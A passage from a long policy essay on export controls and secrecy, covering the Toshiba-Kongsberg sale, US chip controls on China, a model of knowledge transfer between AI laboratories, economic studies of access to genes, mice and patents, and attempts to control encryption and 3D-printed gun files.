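In 1981 a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB arranged to buy four nine-axis machines from Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, for $17.4 million. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) explains how the sale got past the authorities. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that the machines had only two axes and would help a civilian electricity project. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian company, supplied the computers that controlled the machines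 and told its government that the computers were for less capable ones. The equipment went to a Leningrad shipyard. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four five-axis machines, disguised as drilling machines, for another $10.7 million.

The Soviet buyers also paid for skill. Computer specialists set up the Norwegian controllers in the shipyard, and the deal included a five-year service agreement. Like Moses Brown with his spinning frame, the buyers had learned that a machine is worth much less without people who know how to run it.

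Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were already selling the Soviet Union similar equipment. *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*, in the Los Angeles Times, describes a Norwegian police report which found that European and Japanese companies had broken the rules for ten years. One Kongsberg subsidiary alone had sold the Soviet Union 140 computerised devices for milling machines through other countries between 1974 and 1984.

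American intelligence first learned of the Toshiba purchases in 1986. Japan denied the allegations several times and admitted the violation only in mid-1987, about six years after the first sale. It then barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost the company an estimated $100 million or more in sales. The US Congress added trade sanctions in 1988.

### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

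The American government maintained that the machines had helped. An official statement of September 1987 (Reagan Library, 1987) called the sale a graphic example of the damage such diversions could do, and linked the machines to the Soviet programme for quieting submarines. Some people alleged that Soviet submarines had become 20 times quieter in a very short time. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range wide enough to suggest that nobody had measured it.

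The first two Toshiba machines were in place by the end of 1983, so they cannot explain improvements in submarines that were already at sea, such as the Victor III class, which entered service in the late 1970s. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported, two years before the scandal, that the Soviet navy had begun to concentrate on quieter submarines about ten years earlier. According to The National Interest's *Russia Can Thank Its Spies for the Victor III Submarine*, some people in naval circles called the Victor IIIs "Walker submarines" because they believed that secrets sold by John Walker, a US Navy officer who spied for Moscow, had made them quieter. The nickname doesn't prove that Walker was responsible, and American experts also credited better-machined engines and hull coatings that absorb sonar.

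Some of the officials who made the strongest claims also wanted more money for submarines. In *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer who worked on the investigation recalled that many people in the Defense Department had used and leaked intelligence about the sale to argue for sharp increases in that spending. The machines most likely helped the Soviet navy make good propellers more quickly, as part of a programme to quiet its submarines that was already well under way.

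### How many years CoCom bought

Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later used documents from a Soviet defector to calculate that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later, which it blamed on Soviet acquisition of Western technology. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, and both came from the department that ran or defended the controls. Philip Hanson, in a study that *Hard Then, Harder Now* calls authoritative, concluded more cautiously that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development.

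The Soviet economy may have done more than CoCom's export controls to preserve the Western lead. The country could obtain one generation of machines but couldn't produce the next. Factory managers had quotas to meet, and trying new technology put those quotas at risk. The Soviet chemical industry came to depend on imported plants instead of learning to build its own. At one plant, the managers made British suppliers expand the instruction "open valve A" to tell workers to use both hands and turn the valve three times counterclockwise. Electronics engineers copied Western production lines, but by the time a copy was running, Western firms had moved on.

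The scandal may also have hurt American machine-tool makers. *The End of Export Controls*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, claims that the United States responded with controls so tight that most of its machine-tool makers went out of business. But Japanese competitors had been taking their customers for years, so the controls are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

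### The chokepoint in chipmaking

Modern chipmaking equipment is a much better target for control than spinning frames or milling machines. A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells them. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process after a length, such as 14 or 7 nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations.

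In 2019 the first Trump administration required licences for American sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The Biden administration extended the controls to the whole Chinese chip industry on 7 October 2022. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* says the administration aimed to prevent China from obtaining advanced chips, the equipment to make them and the relevant know-how. According to War on the Rocks (2023), officials meant to freeze Chinese chipmaking at the 14-nanometre generation. Greg Allen of CSIS, quoted in RealClearMarkets' *China Has Withstood the Export Restrictions That Hold the US Back* (2026), saw this as a break with earlier policy, because the United States had previously tried to stay two generations ahead and was now trying to push China below the level it had already reached.

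| Date | Change in American policy |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Licences for sales to Huawei |
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and expertise for all of China |
| October 2023 | Revised chip thresholds, more types of equipment, licence requirements for 43 more countries |
| December 2024 | Another 24 types of equipment, more software tools, and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need |
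| Spring 2025 | Restrictions on chip-design software and on Nvidia's H20, an AI chip made to comply with earlier rules |
| By August 2025 | Design software and H20 sales allowed again |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers |

Under the foreign direct product rule, American officials can require a licence for a product made in another country if its maker used American technology. Nineteenth-century Britain could search ships in its own ports but had no comparable power over what a Belgian workshop sold.

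The administration lifted the restriction on design software within months, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese critical minerals, so it did not last long enough for anyone to judge its effect. It might have been a strong control, since chip companies design each new generation with this software and American suppliers dominate the market. Enforcement also had gaps. Students at Tsinghua University in Beijing told a researcher that they used the leading American design programs through back channels or special licences, then sent their designs to TSMC in Taiwan for manufacture.

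Policy on AI chips changed direction too. The H200 decision came only eight months after the administration restricted the much weaker H20. CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures* argues that the spread of technology over thirty years has left the United States much less able to deny it to others. It cites earlier controls on satellites and encryption, which foreign companies exploited by advertising their products as free of American restrictions.

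### How the chip controls leak

Chips are easier to smuggle than a cotton mill. A few small boxes can hold chips worth a fortune, and enough boxes can supply a supercomputer. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites investigative reports that smugglers took about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China during the early months of the second Trump administration. American officials told CSIS that Chinese and Russian buyers can set up a shell company in days, while investigators may need years to expose it.

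Chinese companies also had legal ways around the controls. In 2023 they could rent access to banned Nvidia chips from American cloud providers, and in 2024 the US government started asking those providers to check who their customers were. The United States often announced new controls before its allies did, and Chinese firms used the gap to stockpile chips, chemicals and DUV machines. Allen complains that the US government updates the controls about once a year, while buyers look for loopholes every day.

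Equipment is harder to hide and harder to use without help. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* says that controls cannot stop all exports of chip technology but may work on chipmaking equipment. The machines also need maintenance, and in 2025 American officials negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan to stop ASML and Tokyo Electron staff from servicing their companies' machines in Chinese factories. A ban on servicing can make machines less useful after they have been exported, which customs officers in 1840 could not do.

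### What China can make

The Chinese chipmaker SMIC passed the 14-nanometre limit without EUV machines. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC chip, and SMIC later made 5-nanometre chips. Engineers can make such chips with DUV machines by printing the finest layers in several passes. Each extra pass takes time and can introduce errors, which helps explain why SMIC gets far fewer usable chips from each batch than TSMC.

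Two opinion pieces in 2026 treated such results as proof that the controls had failed. RealClearMarkets, citing the research firm TechInsights, reported that SMIC's 5-nanometre chip rivalled what Samsung was producing. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Chip War With China Is Failing* (2026) pointed to new Huawei factories in Shenzhen that could begin commercial production of 7-nanometre chips that year. Neither piece shows how many usable chips the factories produce or at what cost. TSMC began mass-producing 7-nanometre chips in 2018, about five years before the chip in Huawei's phone appeared. China was already behind when the controls began, so the controls can account for only part of that gap.

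The controls have made computing more expensive for Chinese AI developers. One expert estimated that a company without access to Nvidia's H100 might need at least 3,000 of the weaker H800 chips to match 1,000 H100s. Chinese firms compensate by linking large numbers of permitted chips, which uses more energy. They have also learned to build models with less computing power. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that experts compared with the best American ones, though it had reportedly used far fewer and less advanced chips.

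China does not yet have a replacement for ASML. Huawei has opened a large research centre to develop lithography machines and has recruited former employees of ASML and other leading equipment makers. ASML has also alleged that a former employee stole information about its technology and returned to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet produced a working chip.

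### Do controls create the rival they are meant to prevent?

*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that scarcity may be speeding up Chinese innovation, because companies must write more efficient software and combine different kinds of chips. Steinfeld (2025) warns that controls give the Chinese government and its companies more reason to invest in technology at home, including in directions that the United States may be unable to control. A Chinese toolmaker that could not compete with ASML or an American company in an open market may now find buyers who have no alternative, just as Belgian machine makers benefited when Britain refused to supply their customers.

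The case is plausible but hard to test, because China was already spending heavily on its chip industry before the United States imposed any of these rules, and nobody can observe how quickly its toolmakers would have improved without them. A control that encourages substitutes can still cause delay. If China needs ten years to build what it could have bought immediately, it loses ten years of access even if it ends up with its own industry. Whether this helps the United States depends on what it does during those years and on whether it prefers a dependent rival now to an independent one later.

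### Suppliers, skill and allies

| | Britain, to 1843 | CoCom, 1949–1994 | Chip controls since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Many British workshops, then Belgian, French and Swiss ones | Firms in several member countries | One for EUV machines, and few for much other equipment |
| Tacit knowledge | Essential at first, later partly built into machine tools | The Soviet Union bought it with the machines but spread it poorly | Essential, and China is recruiting people who have it |
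| Unity | One government, with its industries divided | A common list with thousands of exceptions | Separate national rules, and a target that is a major customer |
| Delay | 22 years before the first successful American mill, only partly because of the law | Two to five years in electronics, by one official estimate | About five years behind TSMC on a 7-nanometre phone chip, only partly because of the controls |

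The number of suppliers matters because a single willing seller can undo a ban. Toshiba Machine gave in and sold its machines once French companies were selling similar ones, since refusing would only have given the business to a competitor. ASML has no competitor in EUV, so this is the strongest chokepoint of the three cases, but it covers only EUV. SMIC could still get DUV machines and use them to make chips that the rules were meant to stop it from making.

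Tacit knowledge protects a technology only while the people who have it don't leave. Britain tried to keep its skilled workers from emigrating until 1824, but its machine tools were already making some of their skills less important. Chipmaking still depends heavily on engineers who know how to keep thousands of sensitive parts working together. This is why a ban on maintenance can be effective, and why Huawei hires from ASML. The Soviet Union obtained both machines and expertise but could not spread the knowledge through its economy. Chinese companies have repeatedly spread such knowledge through China's economy, for example in solar panels and batteries, so a leak to China is likely to matter more than the same leak to the Soviet Union did.

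Allies found it easier to agree on export controls during the Cold War. CoCom's members feared the Soviet Union, and trade with its bloc made up at most a tenth of their total trade. Even so, they quarrelled and cheated. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals that their industries need. The current controls also have no regular committee like CoCom. Each government negotiates separately with Washington and writes its own rules, and the European governments and Japan avoid naming China as the target.

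The controls also reduce the revenue of the companies whose machines they are supposed to protect. CSIS warns that chip and equipment makers in the United States and allied countries have lost substantial Chinese revenue, which would have helped pay for research on their next generation of products. British machine makers made the same complaint to Gladstone, telling him that relaxing the law would bring Lancashire at least £300,000 in orders. If the ban stayed, they expected at most a tenth of that, much of it for models of machines that foreign makers could use to build their own.

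## How much does the next generation depend on access to the last one?

Export controls, patents and trade secrets slow a rival only if the rival would otherwise have built on what they withhold. A company that could find the same improvement on its own within weeks loses little when a competitor keeps it secret. But if developers rely heavily on each other's discoveries, secrecy between them could stop an industry from speeding up, even if no rule restricts the work inside any one company.

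### When laboratories learn from each other

Burtsev extends his model of a single AI developer to a group of them. AI laboratories watch their competitors, exchange scientific information, reuse software, hire from the same pool of people and sometimes use the same models, so an improvement at one can raise research productivity at another. He puts these effects in a table, or matrix, with a row and a column for each laboratory. Each entry is how strongly gains at the column's laboratory raise later productivity at the row's laboratory, divided by how quickly research is getting harder at the row's laboratory.

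For two equal laboratories, A and B, the matrix might look like this:

| | From gains at A | From gains at B |
|---|---|---|
| Later gains at A | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Later gains at B | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Each 0.8 is the reproduction number of one laboratory working alone. Both are below 1, so without exchange between the laboratories the effect of an improvement would die away. If A makes an improvement worth 1 unit, then one development cycle later it has produced 0.8 units at A and 0.3 at B, or 1.1 in total. In the next cycle A gains 0.73 units, made up of 0.8 × 0.8 from its own gains and 0.3 × 0.3 from B's, while B gains 0.48. The total is now 1.21, and it keeps growing by 10 per cent a cycle.

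The growth factor of 1.1 is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the number by which gains multiply each cycle once their split between the laboratories stops changing. Burtsev uses it as the reproduction number of the whole group. If secrecy cuts each transfer from 0.3 to 0.1, the largest eigenvalue falls to 0.9 and the gains shrink toward zero. The break-even transfer is 0.2, so a regulator starting from 0.3 would have to remove a third of the exchange to stop the growth.

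Secrecy is less likely to interrupt the feedback loop when there are more laboratories. If each laboratory has feedback of 0.8 on its own and passes 0.1 to every other, the combined feedback is 1 with three laboratories and 1.2 with five. Secrecy strict enough for two laboratories might therefore fail with five, unless the extra ones mostly repeated each other's discoveries.

Learning also has to run in both directions to strengthen the feedback loop. If B copies from A but A learns nothing from B, the largest eigenvalue stays at 0.8 however much B copies. B progresses faster than it would alone, but its progress doesn't help A produce anything more for B to copy.

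Secrecy between laboratories cannot bring the group's number below that of its strongest member. If one laboratory reaches 1.05 by itself, cutting it off from the others leaves the group's number at 1.05, and only a rule that applied inside that laboratory could lower it further.

Burtsev uses the model to compare three imagined research environments. He measures effort relative to his single-developer scenarios, and the times are for whichever developer reaches the goal first.

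| Environment | Links between developers | Effort | Delay per cycle | Years to AGI | Further years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | Weak, but the leader starts at 1.00 by itself | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.40 | 6.13 |
| Open ecosystem | Strong, with every developer below 1 by itself | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.75 | 2.82 |
| Global competition | Uneven, with every bloc below 1 by itself but about 1.15 together | 1.2 | 1 year | 8.97 | 4.45 |

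The open developers put in 20 per cent less effort than the closed laboratories and take longer to turn one improvement into the next, but they reach both AGI and ASI sooner because they share so much. Global competition produces AGI first, through greater effort, but then takes longer than the open ecosystem to reach ASI.

Burtsev chose the strength of sharing and the other strategic parameters himself, and he calls them all illustrative. Effort, delay and sharing also change together from one environment to the next. The comparison shows that openness could matter more than effort, but a government can't use it to estimate how much sooner AGI would arrive if real laboratories shared more. That estimate would require observing what happens to later research when access to earlier research changes.

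### Access to data and materials

Economists have found several cases outside AI where access changed suddenly for some discoveries but not for similar ones. They can then measure how much other people built on each group.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied one of these occasions, the race to sequence the human genome. The public Human Genome Project posted its gene sequences on an open website within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, sequenced genes from 1999 to 2001 and held rights for up to two years over those the public project had not yet sequenced. Academics could use Celera's data for free in non-commercial research but could not pass it on, and anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for the data, although they knew all of it would be public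 by 2003.

Celera held 1,682 of the 27,882 genes in Williams's data. Between 2001 and 2009 scientists published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 on each of the other genes sequenced in 2001. By 2009 about 3 per cent of the Celera genes and 5.4 per cent of the others had led to a diagnostic test.

Celera's rights probably did not cause all of this gap, because the public project had prioritised some genes of known medical importance. Williams therefore also tracked what changed for each gene when it became public, and compared the 1,047 Celera genes that entered the public domain in 2002 with the 635 that followed in 2003. Across these approaches, Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 per cent.

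The genes released in 2003 soon attracted as many new papers each year as those released in 2002, but no burst of extra research followed to make up for the lost time, so scientists' knowledge of them did not catch up. The results are consistent with one extra year of restriction causing a permanent loss of one year of research.

Williams uses a hypothetical example to explain why companies did not simply buy licences whenever the research was worth doing. In the example, Pfizer, a drug company, might develop a test from a Celera gene. Both companies would gain from agreeing on a price before Pfizer spent anything on research. If they waited until afterwards, Celera could demand more because Pfizer would already have spent the money, and a company that expects such a bad bargain may never start the research. Williams cites a study of chemicals and pharmaceuticals which found that companies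 agreed only 23 per cent of licences in advance.

Loosening the rules on laboratory mice, rather than tightening them, gave a similar result. DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of engineering mice, known as Cre-lox and Onco. Its licence required scientists to report their progress every year, restricted informal exchanges between them and entitled DuPont to revenue from any product they later developed. In 1998 and 1999 the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, negotiated agreements that let academics use the mice without paying royalties.

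*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) tracked citations to 2,171 scientific papers that each introduced a new mouse. The agreements covered 130 of these mice. Most of the others were made with a technique whose owner did not enforce the patent, so access to them had not changed. After the agreements, annual citations to the papers on DuPont's mice rose by 30 per cent relative to this comparison group. The increase was 22 per cent in the first three years after an adjustment period and 43 per cent after that.

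Most of the new work came from outsiders. Citations by senior scientists who had never cited a particular mouse before rose by 38 per cent, while the 13 per cent increase among earlier users was too uncertain to distinguish from no change. The papers also covered a wider range of subjects. Without access, a scientist could try to engineer a new mouse, but this took at least 18 months and might still infringe DuPont's patents.

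The kind of access that matters seems to depend on the type of research. Before the agreements, scientists could already get Onco mice from the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier that distributed them without a licence in defiance of DuPont, but no open supplier had Cre-lox mice. After the agreements, citations rose by 47 per cent for Cre-lox mice and by 27 per cent for Onco mice. The Cre-lox agreement mainly increased basic research, which needed the animals themselves, while the Onco agreement mainly increased applied research, where a lawsuit over a product was a greater danger. The Cre-lox figure rests on only 28 mice, so the difference between the two increases is less certain than the overall result.

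### Permission to use a published invention

Patents usually restrict the use of an invention but not knowledge of it. The inventor can stop others from using it for a limited time and has to publish it in return. If access to the knowledge matters most, patents should hold back later research less than secrecy does.

In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) found that patents on human genes had, on average, no important effect on later research and commercial investment. They matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications with data on that later work. Patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented, so simply comparing them with unpatented genes would have been misleading. Sampat and Williams used two methods that dealt with this problem, and both indicated the same result.

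This seems to contradict the Celera result, since both studies concern rights over genes and share an author. The most likely explanation is that Celera controlled the data itself, while a patent owner has to reveal the invention. That can't be the whole explanation, because academics could look at Celera's data without paying. Celera's customers also had to deal with a single company under an unusual contract, and a company planning a test could not be sure what a licence would eventually cost.

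Permission mattered more in the case of the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly. In 1956 Bell settled an antitrust lawsuit by agreeing to license all its existing patents without royalties. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other companies. VoxEU's summary of the research, *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation*, reports that citations of Bell's patents by other companies rose by 17 per cent, or about 1,000 citations, in the first five years. More than two thirds of the increase came from young and small companies and from individual inventors.

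The lasting increase occurred only outside telecommunications. Bell both ran telephone networks and made the equipment for them, and it had been accused in the lawsuit of shutting competitors out of the equipment market. A rival could now use Bell's telephone patents for free but might still have no one to sell equipment to. Free access speeds up later work only where nothing else is blocking it. Similarly, a more capable AI model adds little to research that has run out of compute.

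The Bell settlement also differed from an ordinary gene patent in scale. It removed the threat of a lawsuit over every patent in a dominant company's portfolio at once, and it set the price at zero in advance, so newcomers did not have to bargain with Bell. An average over many gene patents could hide a few owners whose demands did as much damage as Bell's.

### Secrecy by order

A wartime programme in the United States restricted access to inventions much more than any patent does. Between 1940 and 1945 the US patent office issued secrecy orders on about 11,200 patent applications, roughly one in 25. It withheld the patents, and from 1941 an inventor who disclosed an invention under such an order risked two years in prison. The government lifted most of the orders together in November 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses this abrupt ending to study the effects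 of the secrecy. It excludes patents from the atomic bomb project because many of those stayed secret.

The orders largely succeeded in hiding the inventions. New technical terms from the titles of secret patents seldom appeared in other patents or in the wider literature until after the war. But inventions that stayed secret for a long time received fewer citations later, and Gross traces this to a missing generation of follow-on inventions. People who could not read about an invention did not improve on it, so later inventors could not build on those improvements.

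ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019) reports, from an earlier draft of the study, that later inventors cited secret patents 15 per cent more often if the patents were filed in 1945 rather than 1940. A secrecy order issued in 1940 could last five years, while one issued in 1945 usually lasted months. Because the figure compares long secrecy with short secrecy, the reduction in citations relative to no secrecy was probably larger.

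Companies that received many secrecy orders also moved their patenting away from the affected technologies, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Large companies suffered less. An inventor under a secrecy order could not sell the invention to the public, whereas a company that chooses to keep its own secrets still benefits from them. In Burtsev's terms, the programme therefore weakened the diagonal of the matrix as well as the transfers.

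The American government still has this power, though it issued only 1,171 orders among 5.8 million patent applications between 2005 and 2015, or about one in 5,000. If the power were extended to AI research, a company could avoid an order by not applying for a patent.

### How far a restriction could lower the reproduction number

Where these studies found an effect, later research usually rose or fell by between 15 and 30 per cent, and most of it went ahead with or without easier access. The studies counted papers, patents and tests, so none of them measured the entries in Burtsev's matrix, which concern research productivity. A citation shows that someone used an earlier idea, but not how much time it saved.

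As a rough illustration, suppose a restriction reduced the transfer between the two laboratories in the earlier example by the same 20 to 30 per cent that Williams found for Celera. The transfer would fall from 0.3 to between 0.21 and 0.24, and the reproduction number from 1.1 to between 1.01 and 1.04, so the pair would still accelerate, but only just. If the transfer had started at 0.25, the same restriction would have lowered the reproduction number to 1 or slightly below. A moderate loss of access could therefore stop a group from accelerating if it is already close to the threshold, but would make little difference to one well above it.

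Restrictions also change who does the research. In both the mouse and Bell studies, newcomers accounted for most of the response to freer access, so secrecy tends to leave a field to those already in it. This could affect whether a new idea revives progress after a burst has died down. Freer access to the mice led scientists to try more varied lines of research, which might produce such ideas.

Economists usually consider the loss of follow-on research harmful, but a regulator trying to slow a feedback loop might want some research to be lost. The regulator can't easily choose which research that is. Celera's rights held back medical tests as well as other follow-on work, and secrecy about AI models could hold back outside research on their safety.

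Openness could also reduce the incentive to make the first discovery. Williams leaves open whether Celera would have tried to sequence the human genome without the prospect of rights over the genes it sequenced. After Celera began, the public project moved its target date forward from 2005 to 2003. The 2016 version of Murray and colleagues' mouse study found that freer access did not reduce the creation of new mice. Most of those mice came from academics, who had reasons other than licence fees to make them.

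### What AI laboratories take from one another

Knowledge moves between AI laboratories, but how much it speeds up the next generation is less clear. Burtsev lists the transfer of improvements between organisations among the quantities researchers need to measure. The figure of 0.3 in the example above is therefore an assumption, not an estimate for real companies.

Published papers are the best-known form of access to the previous generation. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it the following year for its first GPT model. A rival laboratory that knows which experiment succeeded can skip many that failed. It still has to make the method work with its own data and software, and a paper may leave out the details that took longest to get right.

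A released model gives rivals the product itself, as the Jackson Laboratory gave scientists the mouse. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and modify them instead of training a model from scratch. Newcomers without much compute benefit most. A leading laboratory may learn less from the model, because the parameters alone don't reveal the training data or the failed attempts.

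Laboratories can also learn from models that their owners have not released. In distillation, a developer trains its own model to imitate outputs collected from a stronger one. AI companies commonly forbid customers to use outputs to build a competing model, much as Celera forbade commercial use without a licence. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence suggesting that DeepSeek had distilled its models.

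Copying from a leader helps the follower catch up, but it strengthens the loop between them only if the leader gets something back. American laboratories could have learned something from DeepSeek, which released its model and published a paper on how it had trained it. We would need the laboratories' internal records to know whether they learned much from the paper that they didn't already know.

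Staff know things that papers leave out. An engineer who changes jobs may know which approaches failed and why, and restrictions on publishing or downloading would not stop the new employer from learning this. Many of Brown and Sharpe's best people left to start their own machine-tool firms, and former OpenAI employees similarly founded Anthropic in 2021. Counting such moves would be fairly easy, but working out how much they sped up the new employer's progress would be much harder, because fast-growing laboratories also attract more people.

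The same problem affects every route. If two laboratories release similar models a few months apart, one may have copied the other, or both may have followed the same public research. To tell which happened, a researcher would need a case like the mouse agreements, in which access to some methods changed suddenly while access to comparable ones did not. A laboratory's decision to stop publishing on one subject might provide such a case. The researcher would also need to know when each competitor first used a method, and companies could give those dates to an independent auditor without disclosing the methods.

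The balance may already be shifting from transfers between laboratories toward internal gains. AI companies use new systems internally first, so an improvement can help its owner develop the next model before a rival sees any of it. If AI does more of the research during that period, each laboratory's own reproduction number will probably rise faster than the transfers between laboratories. The industry would then look more like Burtsev's closed laboratories, where the leader starts at the threshold without anyone's help, so restricting exchange can do little to bring the group below it.

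## Can a published design be called back?

Secrecy slows rivals only while the owner controls the design. After publication, a regulator has to deal with copies that work as well as the original and cost almost nothing to make. A customs officer who seized part of a spinning frame left the smuggler with an incomplete machine, but deleting a file from one computer does not affect the copies on others. This makes open distribution the hardest case for anyone trying to interrupt a feedback loop. The US government tried to control encryption software in the 1990s and, starting in 2013, gun designs, but recovered neither. Open-weight AI models now raise the same problem. When officials cannot control the files, they tend to regulate the equipment that uses them, which works much better for some kinds of equipment than others.

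### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption turns a message into a form that only someone with the right key can read. The United States long treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. In June 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. Zimmermann (2001) recalled in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* that he sent it to two friends. One posted it to Peacenet, a network that political activists used worldwide. The other uploaded it to Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, and marked it "US only" at Zimmermann's request.

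Foreigners could copy the file despite the label. Zimmermann (2021) recounts in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* that volunteer engineers soon offered improvements, and that he and they released a second version in September 1992 with better cryptography and support for ten foreign languages. One cycle of PGP's development loop had taken place in public over about 15 months.

Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years. According to the Internet Hall of Fame, they subpoenaed his email records, and he could communicate with his former collaborators overseas only through lawyers. The investigation therefore hindered the people improving PGP, who were one part of its feedback loop, but it could not recall any copies, and it made the program more popular. In January 1996 the government told Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois, that it would not prosecute Zimmermann over the Usenet posting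 (Dubois, 1996, *News Release*).

Zimmermann made the export rules look absurd in 1995 by publishing PGP's complete source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book with MIT Press. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) admitted that the book was mostly "boring source code" and said he was publishing it for the sake of civil liberties. He then applied for a licence to export it. BRG's *Pretty, Pretty, Pretty Good Privacy* describes the government's dilemma. If officials allowed the export, they would struggle to explain why sending the same text electronically was a crime. If they refused, a court would probably overrule them and might undermine every other control on cryptography. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition of PGP and turned it back into a working program.

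Meanwhile the mathematician Daniel Bernstein had sued the government for the right to publish his encryption program. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher wrote in the court's opinion that the export rules worked as a "prepublication licensing scheme", a kind of restriction on speech that American courts rarely allow. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before they did. People still often cite the case as establishing that code is speech. In April 2000 the court sent it back to a lower court. The same month a different appeals court held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects source code.

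The new rules, issued in January 2000, let people post encryption source code online after notifying the government, and let companies sell ordinary encryption products to most countries. The companies had lobbied for this for years. Under the old rules, they could usually export only products with weak encryption, so a foreign customer who wanted strong encryption could buy it from someone else. A George Washington University survey in 1999 counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

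### Copying, speech and commerce

Nobody could recall PGP after June 1991 because copies had spread. The government also gave up on later versions, even though Zimmermann and his publisher could be found and a court could have punished them for releasing the next one. Free-speech law made punishing them risky. A country without such a law could have driven PGP's development underground or abroad, even with the first version still in circulation.

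The government let companies sell strong encryption abroad mostly because the ban was costing American companies sales without keeping the technology from foreigners. Neither copying nor free speech required this change. A judge could have protected Bernstein's right to publish a program while leaving a ban on commercial exports in place.

The export controls did have an effect while they lasted. For much of the 1990s, the international editions of American web browsers had weaker encryption than the domestic ones, and most people use whatever their software comes with. In 2015, after the controls had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old "export-grade" keys, which attackers could exploit. The policy had left many people who didn't seek out strong encryption with a weaker kind, without keeping it from those who did.

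Officials also tried to regulate equipment. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government kept a copy of each chip's key. Few people bought the phones, a researcher found a flaw in the design, and the administration dropped the idea. The encryption program PGP could run on any home computer, so regulators had no scarce machine to control.

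### The gun files

Printed guns began with a similar release. A 3D printer builds an object layer by layer from a digital design. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Analysis of Settlement Agreement Reached in 3D Gun Printing Case* says that Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by Cody Wilson, posted gun-related design files online in December 2012. In May 2013 it added the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of printed parts. *Cody Wilson, 2A group reach settlement with Feds* (2018) reports that people downloaded the files nearly 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then ordered the company to take them down, citing arms export rules. Wilson complied, but people who had already downloaded the files still had their copies.

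Defense Distributed sued the government in 2015 and at first lost in both the trial and appeal courts. In April 2018 the government was still arguing that printed weapons threatened world peace and national security. Later that month it agreed to settle and allow the files to be distributed immediately, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight* (2019). A State Department spokesperson said government lawyers had expected to lose on free-speech grounds. Several states challenged the settlement, and a federal judge overturned the decision to release the files. The judge's reasons, quoted by the Washington State Attorney General's Office, were procedural. The State Department had not explained why it no longer considered the files dangerous. In 2020 the Commerce Department took over the rules and began requiring a licence to post gun files that a printer could use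 directly.

New Jersey separately made it a crime in 2018 to give computer files for making guns to anyone in the state who was not a licensed gun manufacturer. Defense Distributed challenged the law, and a federal appeals court rejected the challenge in February 2026. Writing for the court in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) held that the First Amendment covers some computer code, but not purely functional code that nobody uses or intends to use to express anything. The court did not decide whether the gun files contained protected code. It dismissed the case because the company had said too little about the files and had turned down an earlier chance to say more.

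In August 2026 the company asked the Supreme Court to take the case (U.S. Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026). In its petition, Defense Distributed (2026) asks whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates something, or only code that shows further signs of being expressive. The answer could matter well beyond guns. An AI model's trained parameters, for example, are mostly long lists of numbers, which are harder to describe as expression than a program that one person wrote and another can read.

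New Jersey's law changed what the original publisher does. Defense Distributed now screens visitors to its website and refuses to send files to unlicensed people in New Jersey or to anyone outside the United States. A law can have this effect on an identifiable company with assets, but someone in New Jersey can still get the same files from an anonymous person who has no assets.

### From the file to the printer

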